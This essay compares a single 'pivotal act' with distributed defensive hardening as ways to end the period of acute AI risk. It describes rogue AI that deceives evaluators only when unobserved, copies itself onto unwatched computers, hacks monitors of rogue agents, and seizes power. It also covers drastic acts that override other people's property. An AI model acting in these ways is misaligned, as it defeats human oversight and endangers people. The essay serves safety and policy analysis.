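# Many AI Systems Hardening the World, or One Decisive Act: Two Plans for the First Powerful AI

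## The period of acute risk and two plans for ending it

The period of acute risk is the time when someone could build or release an AI system that causes an irreversible catastrophe, and nothing reliably prevents it. People who worry about this expect the period to begin when developers can build systems that can do most of the research and engineering humans now do. It ends when nobody can release a catastrophic system any more, or when such a system could do little harm even if released.

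People who expect a period of acute risk disagree about how to use the first very powerful AI systems. Some want a single, highly trusted system to take one drastic step that stops everyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Others want many less trusted systems, working for many institutions, to do limited defensive jobs until attackers and rogue AI can do little harm. Both camps fear that even if one developer builds a safe system, someone else will build a dangerous one.

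### What people fear from the first very powerful systems

A system that can do most scientific and technical work can also find flaws in software, design weapons and help to build its own successors. Its owner could run many copies at once, each with skills that take a specialist years to acquire. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, which would leave little time to learn from mistakes.

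One fear is that an AI will go rogue, pursuing aims its developers never intended and resisting their control. Ordinary training could produce such a system, because developers reward behaviour that looks good to whoever is judging it and penalise behaviour that looks bad. If the judges catch the system deceiving them and penalise it, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive only where they will not notice. An honest system and a careful deceiver look the same in testing, but they behave differently later, when they get an opportunity that no test offered, such as free access to the internet and a chance to copy themselves onto computers that nobody watches. The deceiver could then exploit security holes, raise money and persuade people to work for it.

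Even a system that does what its user asks can be dangerous, because a malicious user could ask it for a weapon or for help seizing a government. Developers train their systems to refuse such requests, but someone with a copy of the system may be able to train it to stop refusing.

Another danger is the careless developer, who means no harm. Making a system safe enough to sell can take much less work than ruling out a catastrophe, and a different kind of work, because a product that behaves well in normal use may still behave badly when it has a real chance to take power. A company in a hurry stops once it has a version it can sell. Carelessness is therefore one way a rogue system could arise, but it is a separate problem because a developer who does not believe in the danger has little reason to use a better safety method, even when one is available.

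### From the alignment problem to the deployment problem

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what the people responsible for it would want if they fully understood what it was doing, even when they cannot check. Alignment comes in degrees. A modestly aligned system is reliable enough to be trusted with bounded jobs, but not with unchecked power. A bounded job has a stated scope, limited permissions, an output that people can check, and a person or institution answerable for the result.

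Alignment is also specific to each system. If one company trains a very powerful AI and has good grounds to believe it is aligned, a second company's AI, trained on different data with different methods, could still be misaligned. The second company may not know the method that worked, or may know it and decline to do the extra work. Karnofsky points out that even if safety added only about 10% to the effort of a project, the situation would remain nerve-wracking, because so many players might try to build a system without putting in the 10%. Theft adds to the risk, because a thief who takes an AI's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, has nearly everything needed to run a copy and may be less cautious than the owner.

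The first company also can't protect the world by holding back. Karnofsky describes its position as a choice between action risk, the risk that its own system is misaligned and causes the catastrophe, and inaction risk, the risk that someone less careful builds powerful AI while it waits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic than Karnofsky about alignment. He has argued that, in the best case, there will be a period of somewhere between three months and two years when only a very few actors have AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad abilities at or above the human level). After that, he argues, too many people will have something that could destroy the world if they scaled it up, and one of them will do so.

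Karnofsky therefore divides the task into two problems. The alignment problem is how to make a powerful system safe. The deployment problem is what to do once at least one developer has a powerful, safe system but others could still release dangerous ones. He does not think anyone will solve alignment once and for all, because each more capable generation of systems brings its own version of the problem, so in practice work on the two problems overlaps. Both plans are answers to the deployment problem. They assume that somebody has made at least some progress on alignment, but they differ greatly in how much.

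Karnofsky hopes that at any given moment the careful actors, taken together, can contain the careless ones, either by stopping them from releasing a misaligned system or by stopping the system from causing a catastrophe after its release. Which of these is feasible depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent the attack. In a hypothetical case where careful institutions have five times the resources of all dangerous actors combined, they can defend themselves if blocking an attack takes three times the resources of mounting it, but not if it takes ten times. Karnofsky thinks a balance as lopsided as the second is plausible but not the right default guess. He favours defence, but if the balance did turn out that way, he would have governments suppress dangerous projects, by force if necessary.

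### The two plans

The drastic plan rests on a pivotal act, a single action, normally taken with powerful AI, that decisively raises humanity's chance of getting through the period of acute risk. One candidate listed in *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, is an AI that prevents any hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) from arising. Yudkowsky's stock example is a swarm of microscopic, self-copying machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train and run AI, while leaving everything else alone. Nobody could then train a rival system for some time. He offers this as an illustration, not a proposal, to show how much power a sufficient act would take and how far outside normal politics it would lie, and says the act he actually has in mind would be easier to align. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes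 and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky's requirement that a sufficient act "prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later".

The distributed plan relies on hardening, which means making targets more difficult to attack or damage without attacking anyone or stopping anyone's project. In the simplest example, a hospital group has an AI system search the software it runs for security flaws and write a repair for each one, and the group's engineers test every repair before installing it. A criminal or a rogue AI of similar ability then finds fewer ways in. One hospital group's repairs do almost nothing to protect the world, so the plan calls for banks, power companies, software firms and health agencies to all do this kind of work, with different AI systems and on many sorts of weakness besides software, until a dangerous AI has few easy targets left. No single system needs more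 power than its own job requires, and the plan does not depend on any one developer keeping a lead.

### Frontier systems in late 2026

Neither plan is purely hypothetical any longer, although no system yet clearly does most research and engineering on its own. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's own research. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can hardly check this result. People still run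 the process. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish takes METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reproduces passages in which OpenAI rates its new GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale, and as its first externally released model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement.

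The same systems are noticeably weaker where success is hard to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their November update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing that AI completes far shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trends predict.

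Several companies hold systems of this class. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). All of these are closed, so customers can use them but cannot download the weights. Leads are short-lived. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic overtook Google on a widely cited index within days of Google's release, and in the same week Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model. With developers this close together, making any one company's system safe does little to end the period of acute risk. It is also hard to see, on this evidence, which company would have the long head start that a pivotal act seems to require.

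### Four questions for comparing the plans

- How much alignment does the plan need? A system that can disable every rival project could do enormous damage if its aims were slightly wrong, whereas engineers can review a software repair line by line.
- Whose authority does it need? A hospital may repair its own computers without asking anyone. Destroying other people's chips overrides their owners and the governments that protect them.
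- What happens when a system fails? Many separate systems can cover for one another unless they all fail from the same cause. A single system that acts once for everybody has no such cover.
- Does the danger end? A pivotal act aims to close the period of acute risk, or at least to suspend it for long enough to find a lasting solution. Hardening has to keep pace with each new generation of AI, and its supporters have to show either that defence can stay ahead indefinitely or that something else will eventually take over from it.

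## What a pivotal act is and why some think nothing weaker would do

Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". A beneficial change does not count if later events would soon swamp it. In the debate about AI, people usually apply a more practical test: whether the act would get humanity through the period of acute risk.

The word "pivotal" once covered any event that would matter in a billion years, including disasters such as an AI killing everyone. This left researchers without a separate word for the good events, so by late 2021 they had narrowed "pivotal" to events that secure a win or make one far more likely. They now call the disasters existential catastrophes.

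### Why the definition is narrow

Arbital marks "pivotal act" as a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch but shouldn't. The temptation comes when someone's claim that a project matters for humanity's survival starts to look weak. With enough steps, almost anything can seem relevant to survival. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher would rather write a paper about self-driving lorries putting drivers out of work, which is sure to get finished. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but lorry drivers' jobs are one small influence on growth among thousands, and the paper would make no visible difference to whether countries avoid an arms race.

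The same test excludes some uses of very advanced AI. One hypothetical system outputs only a proof of a theorem that people chose in advance, and a computer checks the proof and then deletes it. This system would be about as safe as a powerful AI can get, and it could help mathematics, which in turn could help alignment research. But nobody knows how to save the world by learning that a particular theorem has a proof, so using the system would not be pivotal.

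According to Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, many people also misuse the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, having picked it up from context. Delay alone does not qualify, but a commenter on the post adds that it can be half of a pivotal act if its backers also have a way to turn the extra years into lasting safety. For example, a six-year delay is enough if they have a second plan that works as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI.

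### The deck of cards

Arbital explains the idea with a deck that holds a few aces and many other cards. Each ace is a superintelligence, red if it turns out well for humanity and black if it turns out badly. The other cards are lesser developments, such as a chess program or a voice assistant. Dealing continues until an ace comes up or some other card stops the game.

The card-deck image responds to a common argument, that companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because customers want them. That may correctly predict what companies build next, but AI development would continue, and voice assistants would not prevent anyone from building general AI later.

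A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues after it. A joker that permanently kept every ace from turning up would also matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better, since it would rule out good outcomes as well as bad ones. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although Arbital calls that last card highly desirable.

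One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act involves no attack. An AI designs a machine that scans human brains and runs them as software, and its operators use the machine to copy fifty researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster than normal. Each copy would do about 27 years of work in a day, and together the fifty would do half a million researcher-years of work in a calendar year. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they could check their work without hurry, whereas normally they would be racing everyone else at equal speed. They would also be the only such copies in existence, so their contribution would not be just one among many similar ones.

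Curing cancer, by contrast, would be wonderful but would not be pivotal. Neither would proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, or making a billion dollars on the stock market. Raising human intelligence would be pivotal if the best enhanced people were clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people, but an expensive treatment that added five IQ points would not be. Arbital treats a gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 as a borderline case.

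### What the usual examples have in common

A pivotal act does not have to be violent, although the best-known example is Yudkowsky's swarm of chip-melting machines. Copying researchers or making people smarter destroys nothing. Even where the act is to prevent hostile superintelligences, the hope expressed on Arbital is for a version that does so temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Another suggestion is to have the fast-running copies of researchers watch AI projects around the world and step in only where one becomes dangerous, which would spare everyone else's property.

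A pivotal act also does not require ruling the world, and ruling the world might not even be enough, since Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage (enough power over all rivals to impose its will) could use it once, to stop dangerous AI projects, and leave everything else alone.

The usual examples share three features. They need technology that nobody has yet, such as molecular machines or brain scanning, so they need an AI that can invent it. A small group gets that technology well before anyone else. And the act works whether or not other people agree to it, which is one reason so many people fear it. For example, it could melt rival developers' chips, or let their competitors think 10,000 times faster than they do.

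### Yudkowsky's argument that no weak act exists

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Several of them fit together into an argument that only a very powerful AI, doing something drastic, could end the period of acute risk:

1. Other developers catch up. Within about two years of the first developer having an AI that could destroy the world, five more will have one. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to do it. If the biggest developers all hold back, they only postpone this.
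2. Nothing is enough unless it stops all of them. A developer that builds a harmless AI and puts it to good use has done nothing about the next developer, who may build a harmful one six months later.
3. People cannot stop them all unaided. If they could, they could do it today. So the AI has to supply something that people could not have worked out or done for themselves.
4. An AI that can supply it is not safe through weakness. A weak system is harmless whatever its aims are, because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. A system that can do what all of humanity cannot does have that ability. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working.

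He concludes that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning no task that a harmless AI could do and that would still protect the world from everyone else's AI. His example of an act that is too weak is releasing a language model on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He thinks that would be nice to have but would not stop any dangerous project.

"Burn all GPUs" is his shorthand for an act of the required size. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed, so he can truthfully say he does not recommend it, as he would have to if nothing smaller would work. He also objects that the machines would have to find chips in the complicated open world, which would make the AI behind them needlessly hard to align. He tests other people's alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system able to shut down every GPU on Earth. In his view, many fail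 at once because they work only on systems too weak for the job.

Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly than Arbital does, to mean an act that keeps other people from building a catastrophic AI. The fifty fast researchers would meet that standard only if they finished their work and somebody used it before a rival built its AI.

### Do rivals catch up?

Large AI companies clearly catch up with one another. Several have systems of the same class, and none keeps a lead for long. It is less certain that small actors will catch up too. In 2026 a blogger from outside alignment research compared each point on Yudkowsky's list with four years of progress. The blogger agrees with most of the list but rejects the claim that nobody can simply decide not to build AGI. The resources needed to train a leading model have grown exponentially since 2022, and producing one takes close cooperation among hundreds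 of thousands of people, so the blogger thinks governments that took the danger seriously could stop AGI from being built for well over two years.

One reply is that Yudkowsky was describing a deadline, since a treaty would help a great deal but somebody in a small country with enough GPUs could eventually build a dangerous system anyway. I think both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different costs. The world's best system keeps getting more expensive to build, but better algorithms make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach. A developer only has to reach the dangerous level to be a threat. Controlling expensive projects is therefore a good approach for now, but it may not work in the long run.

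A short lead over rivals can make a pivotal act seem necessary, but it also makes the act harder to carry out, and perhaps impossible. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI will not be able to make anything like chip-melting machines. Its owners would instead have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them, then maintain elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate into nuclear conflict.

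### Could a weaker AI do something sufficient?

Yudkowsky had already argued about this in September 2021 with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was using an AI to make progress on the alignment problem faster than people can. He thought such a system might be much better than humans at understanding the world but much worse at pursuing goals in it. Humans evolved to survive and compete, so our intelligence comes with a drive for power, but an AI trained on mathematics or science would have had far less use for that drive. Ngo imagined a system that does excellent experiments for a few hours or days but becomes incoherent if it runs for a month.

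Yudkowsky granted some of this. He thought people might be able to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not dangerous, and said he would drop everything to work on that if proving one theorem would save the world, but he knew of no such theorem. He thought alignment research was a completely different kind of task because it involves writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than designing molecular machines, and concluded that anyone who could safely use an AI for alignment research could have used a less dangerous AI for something else first.

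They then discussed an AI that only writes plans, leaving people to carry them out. Ngo thought it would be safer still if the AI planned for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might help a little, but pointed out that a user could give it a description of the real world as the hypothetical. He thought most of the danger lies in the plan itself, because any plan good enough to get past every real-world obstacle has to steer events very effectively, and having people carry it out without fully understanding it does not make it safe. Ngo hoped that training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs molecular machines would kill its operators even if it spent only 1% of its time thinking about how to do it.

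Nate Soares, who moderated the debate and shares much of Yudkowsky's view, suspected that the real disagreement was about how far AI can get with a vast store of fairly shallow patterns. He and Yudkowsky expected such systems to be too weak to either save or destroy the world, which they thought would take a later kind of AI that plans deeply and coherently. Ngo was more hopeful about the earlier kind. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that several "grand challenges" of AI, including chess, fell to systems with far less general ability than people had expected. The chess example helps Ngo less than it seems to, because it shows that narrow systems can do surprisingly hard things but not that they can end the period of acute risk. When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was some evidence for a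 rival view.

The 2026 reassessment takes up the same dispute with newer evidence. Yudkowsky had argued that related skills come together, so you cannot build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The reassessment replies that AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training for particular kinds of work, and that a model improves much faster at the skill it practises than at anything else. If so, developers could improve the skills that help with safety, such as spotting when another model cheats on a task, without adding as much to the skills needed to seize power.

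Several commenters disagreed. One argued that training a model to be a better programmer also makes it a better lawyer, and that nobody can push one skill far ahead of the rest. But the easiest skills to train are those whose results a computer can check, including much of the programming used to build stronger AI, while alignment research depends more on judgement. The useless evaluation designs that METR got from its models also suggest that skills can develop unevenly. Another commenter answered that AI systems have already produced stronger published results in safety research than in making AI more capable, partly because safety experiments need less compute, so the systems can make more attempts. The other side replied that such results are not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

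Skills have turned out to be more separable than Yudkowsky's image suggests, which weakens his case but does not refute it. His claim is about systems strong enough to carry out a pivotal act, and nobody has shown that one exists. The reassessment fairly objects that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" make the claim very hard to test in advance. But one of its critics points out that danger need not grow smoothly with ability. Safety methods could work well on several generations of AI and then fail on the next, even without an unusual jump in ability, so we can't tell from the good behaviour of today's systems whether those methods will keep working.

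### Could people do it without a very powerful AI?

Ngo also suggested using AI to monitor every AGI project in the world, or to give political leaders arguments strong enough to make them restrict AI. Yudkowsky rejected both. He thought governments would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that AI would contribute so little to it that people might as well do it now without it. He thought the arguments would require an AI that was superhuman at manipulating people, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

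Yudkowsky's own position has since made this premise harder to hold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute now campaigns for an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. If such a treaty is achievable and would last, then people can do something of the required size, and the argument no longer shows that a superhuman AI is needed. The reassessment allows for a less hopeful reading, that Yudkowsky has given up on a technical solution and is pursuing a treaty out of desperation.

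Either way, he treats political will as fixed when he argues from "people are not doing this now" to "only a very powerful AI could do it". A much weaker AI could help change it, for example by demonstrating to legislators, under controlled conditions, what a dangerous system can do. The AI would not need the power to stop anyone, because governments already have that power but have not agreed to use it.

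### Does anything short of stopping everyone help?

This premise matters most for hardening, and events since 2022 provide the least evidence about it. In his 2022 reply to the list, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted about half of it but rejected the picture of one decisive act. He thought AI systems too limited for such an act could still reduce the risk, for instance by advancing alignment research or by leaving a rogue AI fewer resources to seize. Yudkowsky considers such contributions hopelessly inadequate.

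Arbital's definition doesn't settle who is right, because many weak acts might together be enough even if no single one is. Under the definition, a card that adds one percentage point to the chance of a red ace is not pivotal. But eighty such cards would raise the chance from 10% to 90%, a change that Arbital does call pivotal. Andrew Critch's pivotal process is an equally large change brought about through many acts by many people and institutions, and it depends on there being enough small acts that add up in this way.

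A commenter on Raemon's post goes further and argues that the search for heroic acts misunderstands how people make complex systems safe. Engineers protect a nuclear power station with safeguards at many points rather than one strong intervention, so that a failure in one part does not spread to the others. The commenter admits that a heroic act sometimes works, and that armed men storming the control room at Chernobyl could have prevented the disaster, but says most safety comes from other sources. With AI, some of it might come from commercial pressure, if aligned systems perform better and developers therefore want them. The world could then gradually become safer without any event that people would recognise as decisive at the time.

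Another commenter answers that AGI has no precedent. Rules of thumb about complex systems may hold almost everywhere, but people who rely on them will not recognize a real exception until it is too late. On this view, the details of how AI works and spreads matter far more than the fact that the situation is complex.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks history has settled the question. But if AGI is so new that we can learn little from experience with complex systems, it is also hard to be confident that many small changes will fail to add up. However, the power station comparison has a weakness too, because a power station's operator can put safeguards wherever they are needed, while a careful AI company cannot install any in a careless competitor's building. Careful companies can only protect the things a dangerous AI might attack, and they have to protect enough of them.

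The discussion under Raemon's post also produced a more modest defence of the idea, which is that a plan must explain how the period of acute risk ends, whether or not a single act ends it. Many proposals sound helpful, but some would leave the world in danger even if people carried out all of them. Supporters of hardening therefore also need to say which small jobs they mean and how those jobs would together end that period.

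## What distributed hardening is and how many small jobs could add up

Hardening, or making targets harder to attack or damage, can protect a hospital's computers, a city's water supply, a population that has never met a new virus, or a voter reading a forged message. The distributed plan puts four conditions on this work:

- Every job is bounded, so that a modestly aligned system can do it.
- Many AI systems share the work, ideally from several developers, so that a fault in one model does not spoil everything.
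- Many institutions are responsible. Each decides what to protect, checks the results and answers for its own mistakes.
- Nobody interferes with anyone else's project. A bank may throw an intruder off its own servers, but it may not break into the intruder's.

A proposal can meet only some of these conditions. If one company's AI repaired all the world's software, it would not interfere with anyone, but everyone would depend on one system and one company. If forty governments agreed to destroy unregistered AI chips, many institutions would share the responsibility, but this would not be hardening because they would be stopping other people's projects.

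### The jobs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, listed many of these jobs by task in a March 2025 essay on using AI labour to make AI safer. The natural institutions to run them are mostly those that already do similar work without much AI.

| Job | Who would run it | What the AI produces |
|---|---|---|
| Securing code | Software companies and the organisations that use their products | A list of flaws, each with a repair and a test |
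| Watching for rogue agents | Cloud companies, banks and network operators, each on its own systems | An alert, with the records behind it, for a person to act on |
| Disease surveillance | Health agencies, hospitals and laboratories that test sewage | An early warning that gives the disease and the place |
| Resisting manipulation | News organisations, social media companies and election authorities | A warning about a suspicious message, with evidence that readers can check |
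| Alignment research | AI developers, universities and independent institutes | Experiments, code and methods that other researchers can repeat |

Alignment research makes later AI systems safer to use, whereas the other jobs protect particular targets. Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important job. It fits the plan because researchers can do it in bounded pieces without interfering with anyone. Some of his other suggestions do not fit, so a supporter of pure hardening has to do without them. These include cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects and, in the extreme case, military enforcement.

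Watching for rogue agents is the hardest job to keep small. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one commenter argued that engineers can already build computers that are practically impossible to hack. Such a computer runs only unmodifiable code, accepts very few inputs, and has several copies of its hardware that check one another, as a satellite might. Another commenter replied that a detector of rogue AI could not work that way, because it would have to read huge amounts of data from untrusted machines and would need constant updates. That makes the detector another target, and a rogue AI that hacked it could stop it from raising the alarm.

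### Why no single act has to be decisive

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano lists three ways aligned systems can reduce the danger without a decisive act. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up free energy, his term for the unclaimed resources and opportunities a rogue AI could use to grow quickly.

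According to the free-energy argument, a new rogue AI starts with little, and to grow fast it needs things that nobody else has taken, such as servers with unpatched flaws, profitable trades that no one has noticed, or paid work that people do slowly and an AI could do cheaply. In a world with few other AIs, it would find plenty of these, and each gain would help it make the next. But if thousands of well-behaved systems have already patched the servers, made the trades and taken the work, the newcomer has to compete with them for what remains. It then grows at roughly their pace, even if nobody has found or fought it.

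This only works if the well-behaved systems are about as capable as the rogue AI. Christiano expects them to be, because he thinks progress will be fairly continuous. He argues that before any AI can overpower humanity with molecular machines, other systems will already have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. If one system did jump far ahead, it could exploit opportunities the others had never noticed. Carlsmith includes free energy in his list but doubts it is the best focus for safety efforts. Commercial competition will probably use up much of it, and an economy full of AI agents also gives a rogue AI more systems to hijack.

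Christiano has since become much more worried about time. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, November 2026), he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high" and said that developers should probably slow down until security and governance are ready. This is compatible with his earlier argument, but he no longer thinks the current pace leaves enough time for small contributions to accumulate.

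Andrew Critch keeps the idea of a decisive change, which he calls a pivotal outcome, but not the idea that a single actor must bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system" that would secure the internet and physically shut down computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it alone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each put part of it in place.

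Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it alarms fewer people. If a company planned to burn all the world's GPUs, its competitors would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and would race to carry out an act of their own first. The company would also have to hire people willing to violate property law and national borders. Its chief executive might worry that they could one day use an AI against the company for the greater good. Critch does not predict that a pivotal process will succeed, and he accepts that coordinating so many institutions takes a lot of effort. Not every such process is hardening, because a network that shuts down other people's computers interferes with them no matter how many countries take part.

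Carlsmith calls a change made up of very many small improvements a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He says the improvements could build on one another through feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up AI research, which produces more capable AI, which speeds up the research again. In another, AI that is safe to use improves alignment methods, security and people's ability to judge risks, which lets people safely use more capable AI to improve them further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to stay ahead of the capability loop or, where it can't, to give people the means to hold capabilities back.

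This plan depends on what Carlsmith calls a sweet spot, a range in which AI is capable enough to greatly improve the world's defences but not yet able to take power from humanity. Hardening widens the range, because an AI that could overrun a badly defended world might fail against a well-defended one. Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists, or that developers would stay in it long enough to benefit. Yudkowsky's argument that there are no weak pivotal acts implies that it doesn't exist. Dividing the work into many small jobs weakens that argument, since no single system has to be strong enough to save the world. But many copies of one model might be strong enough when combined, and that combined strength could also make them dangerous.

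### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, came to a similar plan from a broader set of worries. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), published in November 2023, responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for renewed enthusiasm about technology. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. It means speeding up technologies that make defence easier, and favouring those that spread power instead of concentrating it.

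The two aims support each other. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that when attack is easy, either people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect them and stays in charge permanently. Easy defence lets people safely leave power in many hands, so he wants tools that keep them safe whether or not good people, or good AIs, are in control.

Carlsmith wants to use AI labour on one problem, alignment, while Buterin wants a world that stays free as well as safe, and his concerns include pandemics and authoritarian government. The defences he proposes cover physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information, and many of the technologies he favours, such as indoor air filters, need no AI. This breadth attracts people who have never worried about rogue AI. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First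 has launched a programme inspired by his essay. But a d/acc project can achieve its own goals without making an AI catastrophe any less likely.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all these defences. His first answer was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to do catastrophic harm. Every hospital and laboratory would then have a reason to secure its machines. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. This goes beyond hardening because it would stop other people's projects, but its purpose is to gain time. In November 2026 he welcomed a slower expansion of data centres for the same reason, writing that "we need all the time we can get to better harden the world" (quoted by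 Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*).

Later that month, Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) criticised "Plan C", which, like the pivotal act, relies on one trusted system. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep this plan as an option. Safety-minded companies would race ahead, pause together when AI was about to become really dangerous, and make one system as safe as possible. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin objects that if several groups adopt this plan, each may start to treat the others' progress as a threat. The companies would then be racing one another in the name of protecting the public. Buterin would rather spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation holds a decisive advantage.

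Spreading AI tools also helps attackers. Buterin would limit what a model can do rather than who may use it. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI when it left advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. That may make the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw before a criminal does takes some of the same skills. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, accepts the risk of misuse because he considers concentrated power more dangerous. But he says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. People who expect a period of acute risk already believe that such models are coming, so they need a stronger argument for wide access than his.

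### Securing one hospital group's software

A hypothetical hospital group shows how much authority one of these jobs needs.

1. Management chooses the job, lists the systems that the AI may examine, and makes a named engineer responsible. The group owns its computers, so it needs no outside permission to inspect them. A supplier may own the code of the patient records system, however, and then the contract decides whether the AI may read it.
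2. The AI reads a copy of the code. It needs permission to read the copy and nothing more, so the engineers keep it off the internet and away from patients' data.
3. The AI attacks a test copy of each system to find out which suspected flaws are real. This is the most dangerous permission in the whole job, because the same attack could work on any other hospital with the same software. The engineers therefore confine it to an isolated machine.
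4. The AI writes a repair for each real flaw, with a test in which the attack works before the repair and fails afterwards. It has no authority to install anything.
5. Engineers read the repair and run the test. For some programs the AI may also supply a mathematical proof of security, which a computer can check. People still have to define "secure". Buterin expects AI to help defenders more than hackers, but he warns that such a definition can exceed a thousand lines and still miss something important, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*.
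6. The manager responsible for patient care decides when to install the repair. Engineers try it on a few machines first and keep a way to undo it. Haste can do harm here. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, describes a week in November 2026 with a growing number of cyber incidents. Most came with assurances that no attack had taken place, and the explanations included systems that crashed because of rushed repairs.
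7. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the group reports it privately, and the supplier uses its own authority to issue a repair to every customer. One hospital group's discovery can protect thousands of others in this way. But attackers can study the published repair and go after customers who have not yet installed it.

The group never needs power over an outsider, and the AI can never change a working system by itself. This arrangement makes repairs slower. If attackers' AI finds flaws within minutes and the hospital takes a week to approve a repair, the hospital stays exposed for that week. Its managers will be tempted to let the AI install repairs directly, which would require them to trust it much more.

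### When small contributions add up

Even a very large number of such jobs could leave the world in danger. It depends on what an attacker needs.

Suppose a network has ten ways in. If each attacker knows only one, and equal numbers know each, every repair stops another tenth of the attackers. But an attacker who can try all ten will get in until defenders close the last one, and the first nine repairs only slow it down. Criminals with limited skills usually know few ways in, while a very capable AI could search for all of them. Partial repairs therefore protect less as attackers improve.

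Breaking into one network is not a catastrophe, though. To cause one, a rogue AI would probably have to copy itself out of its developer's computers, find others to run on, gather resources, avoid notice, and then build a weapon or take control of something vital. If it needs every one of those steps, defenders only have to block one. Work at one step can also make work at another more effective. For example, better security forces the AI to make more attempts, and each attempt gives people watching for rogue agents another chance to notice it.

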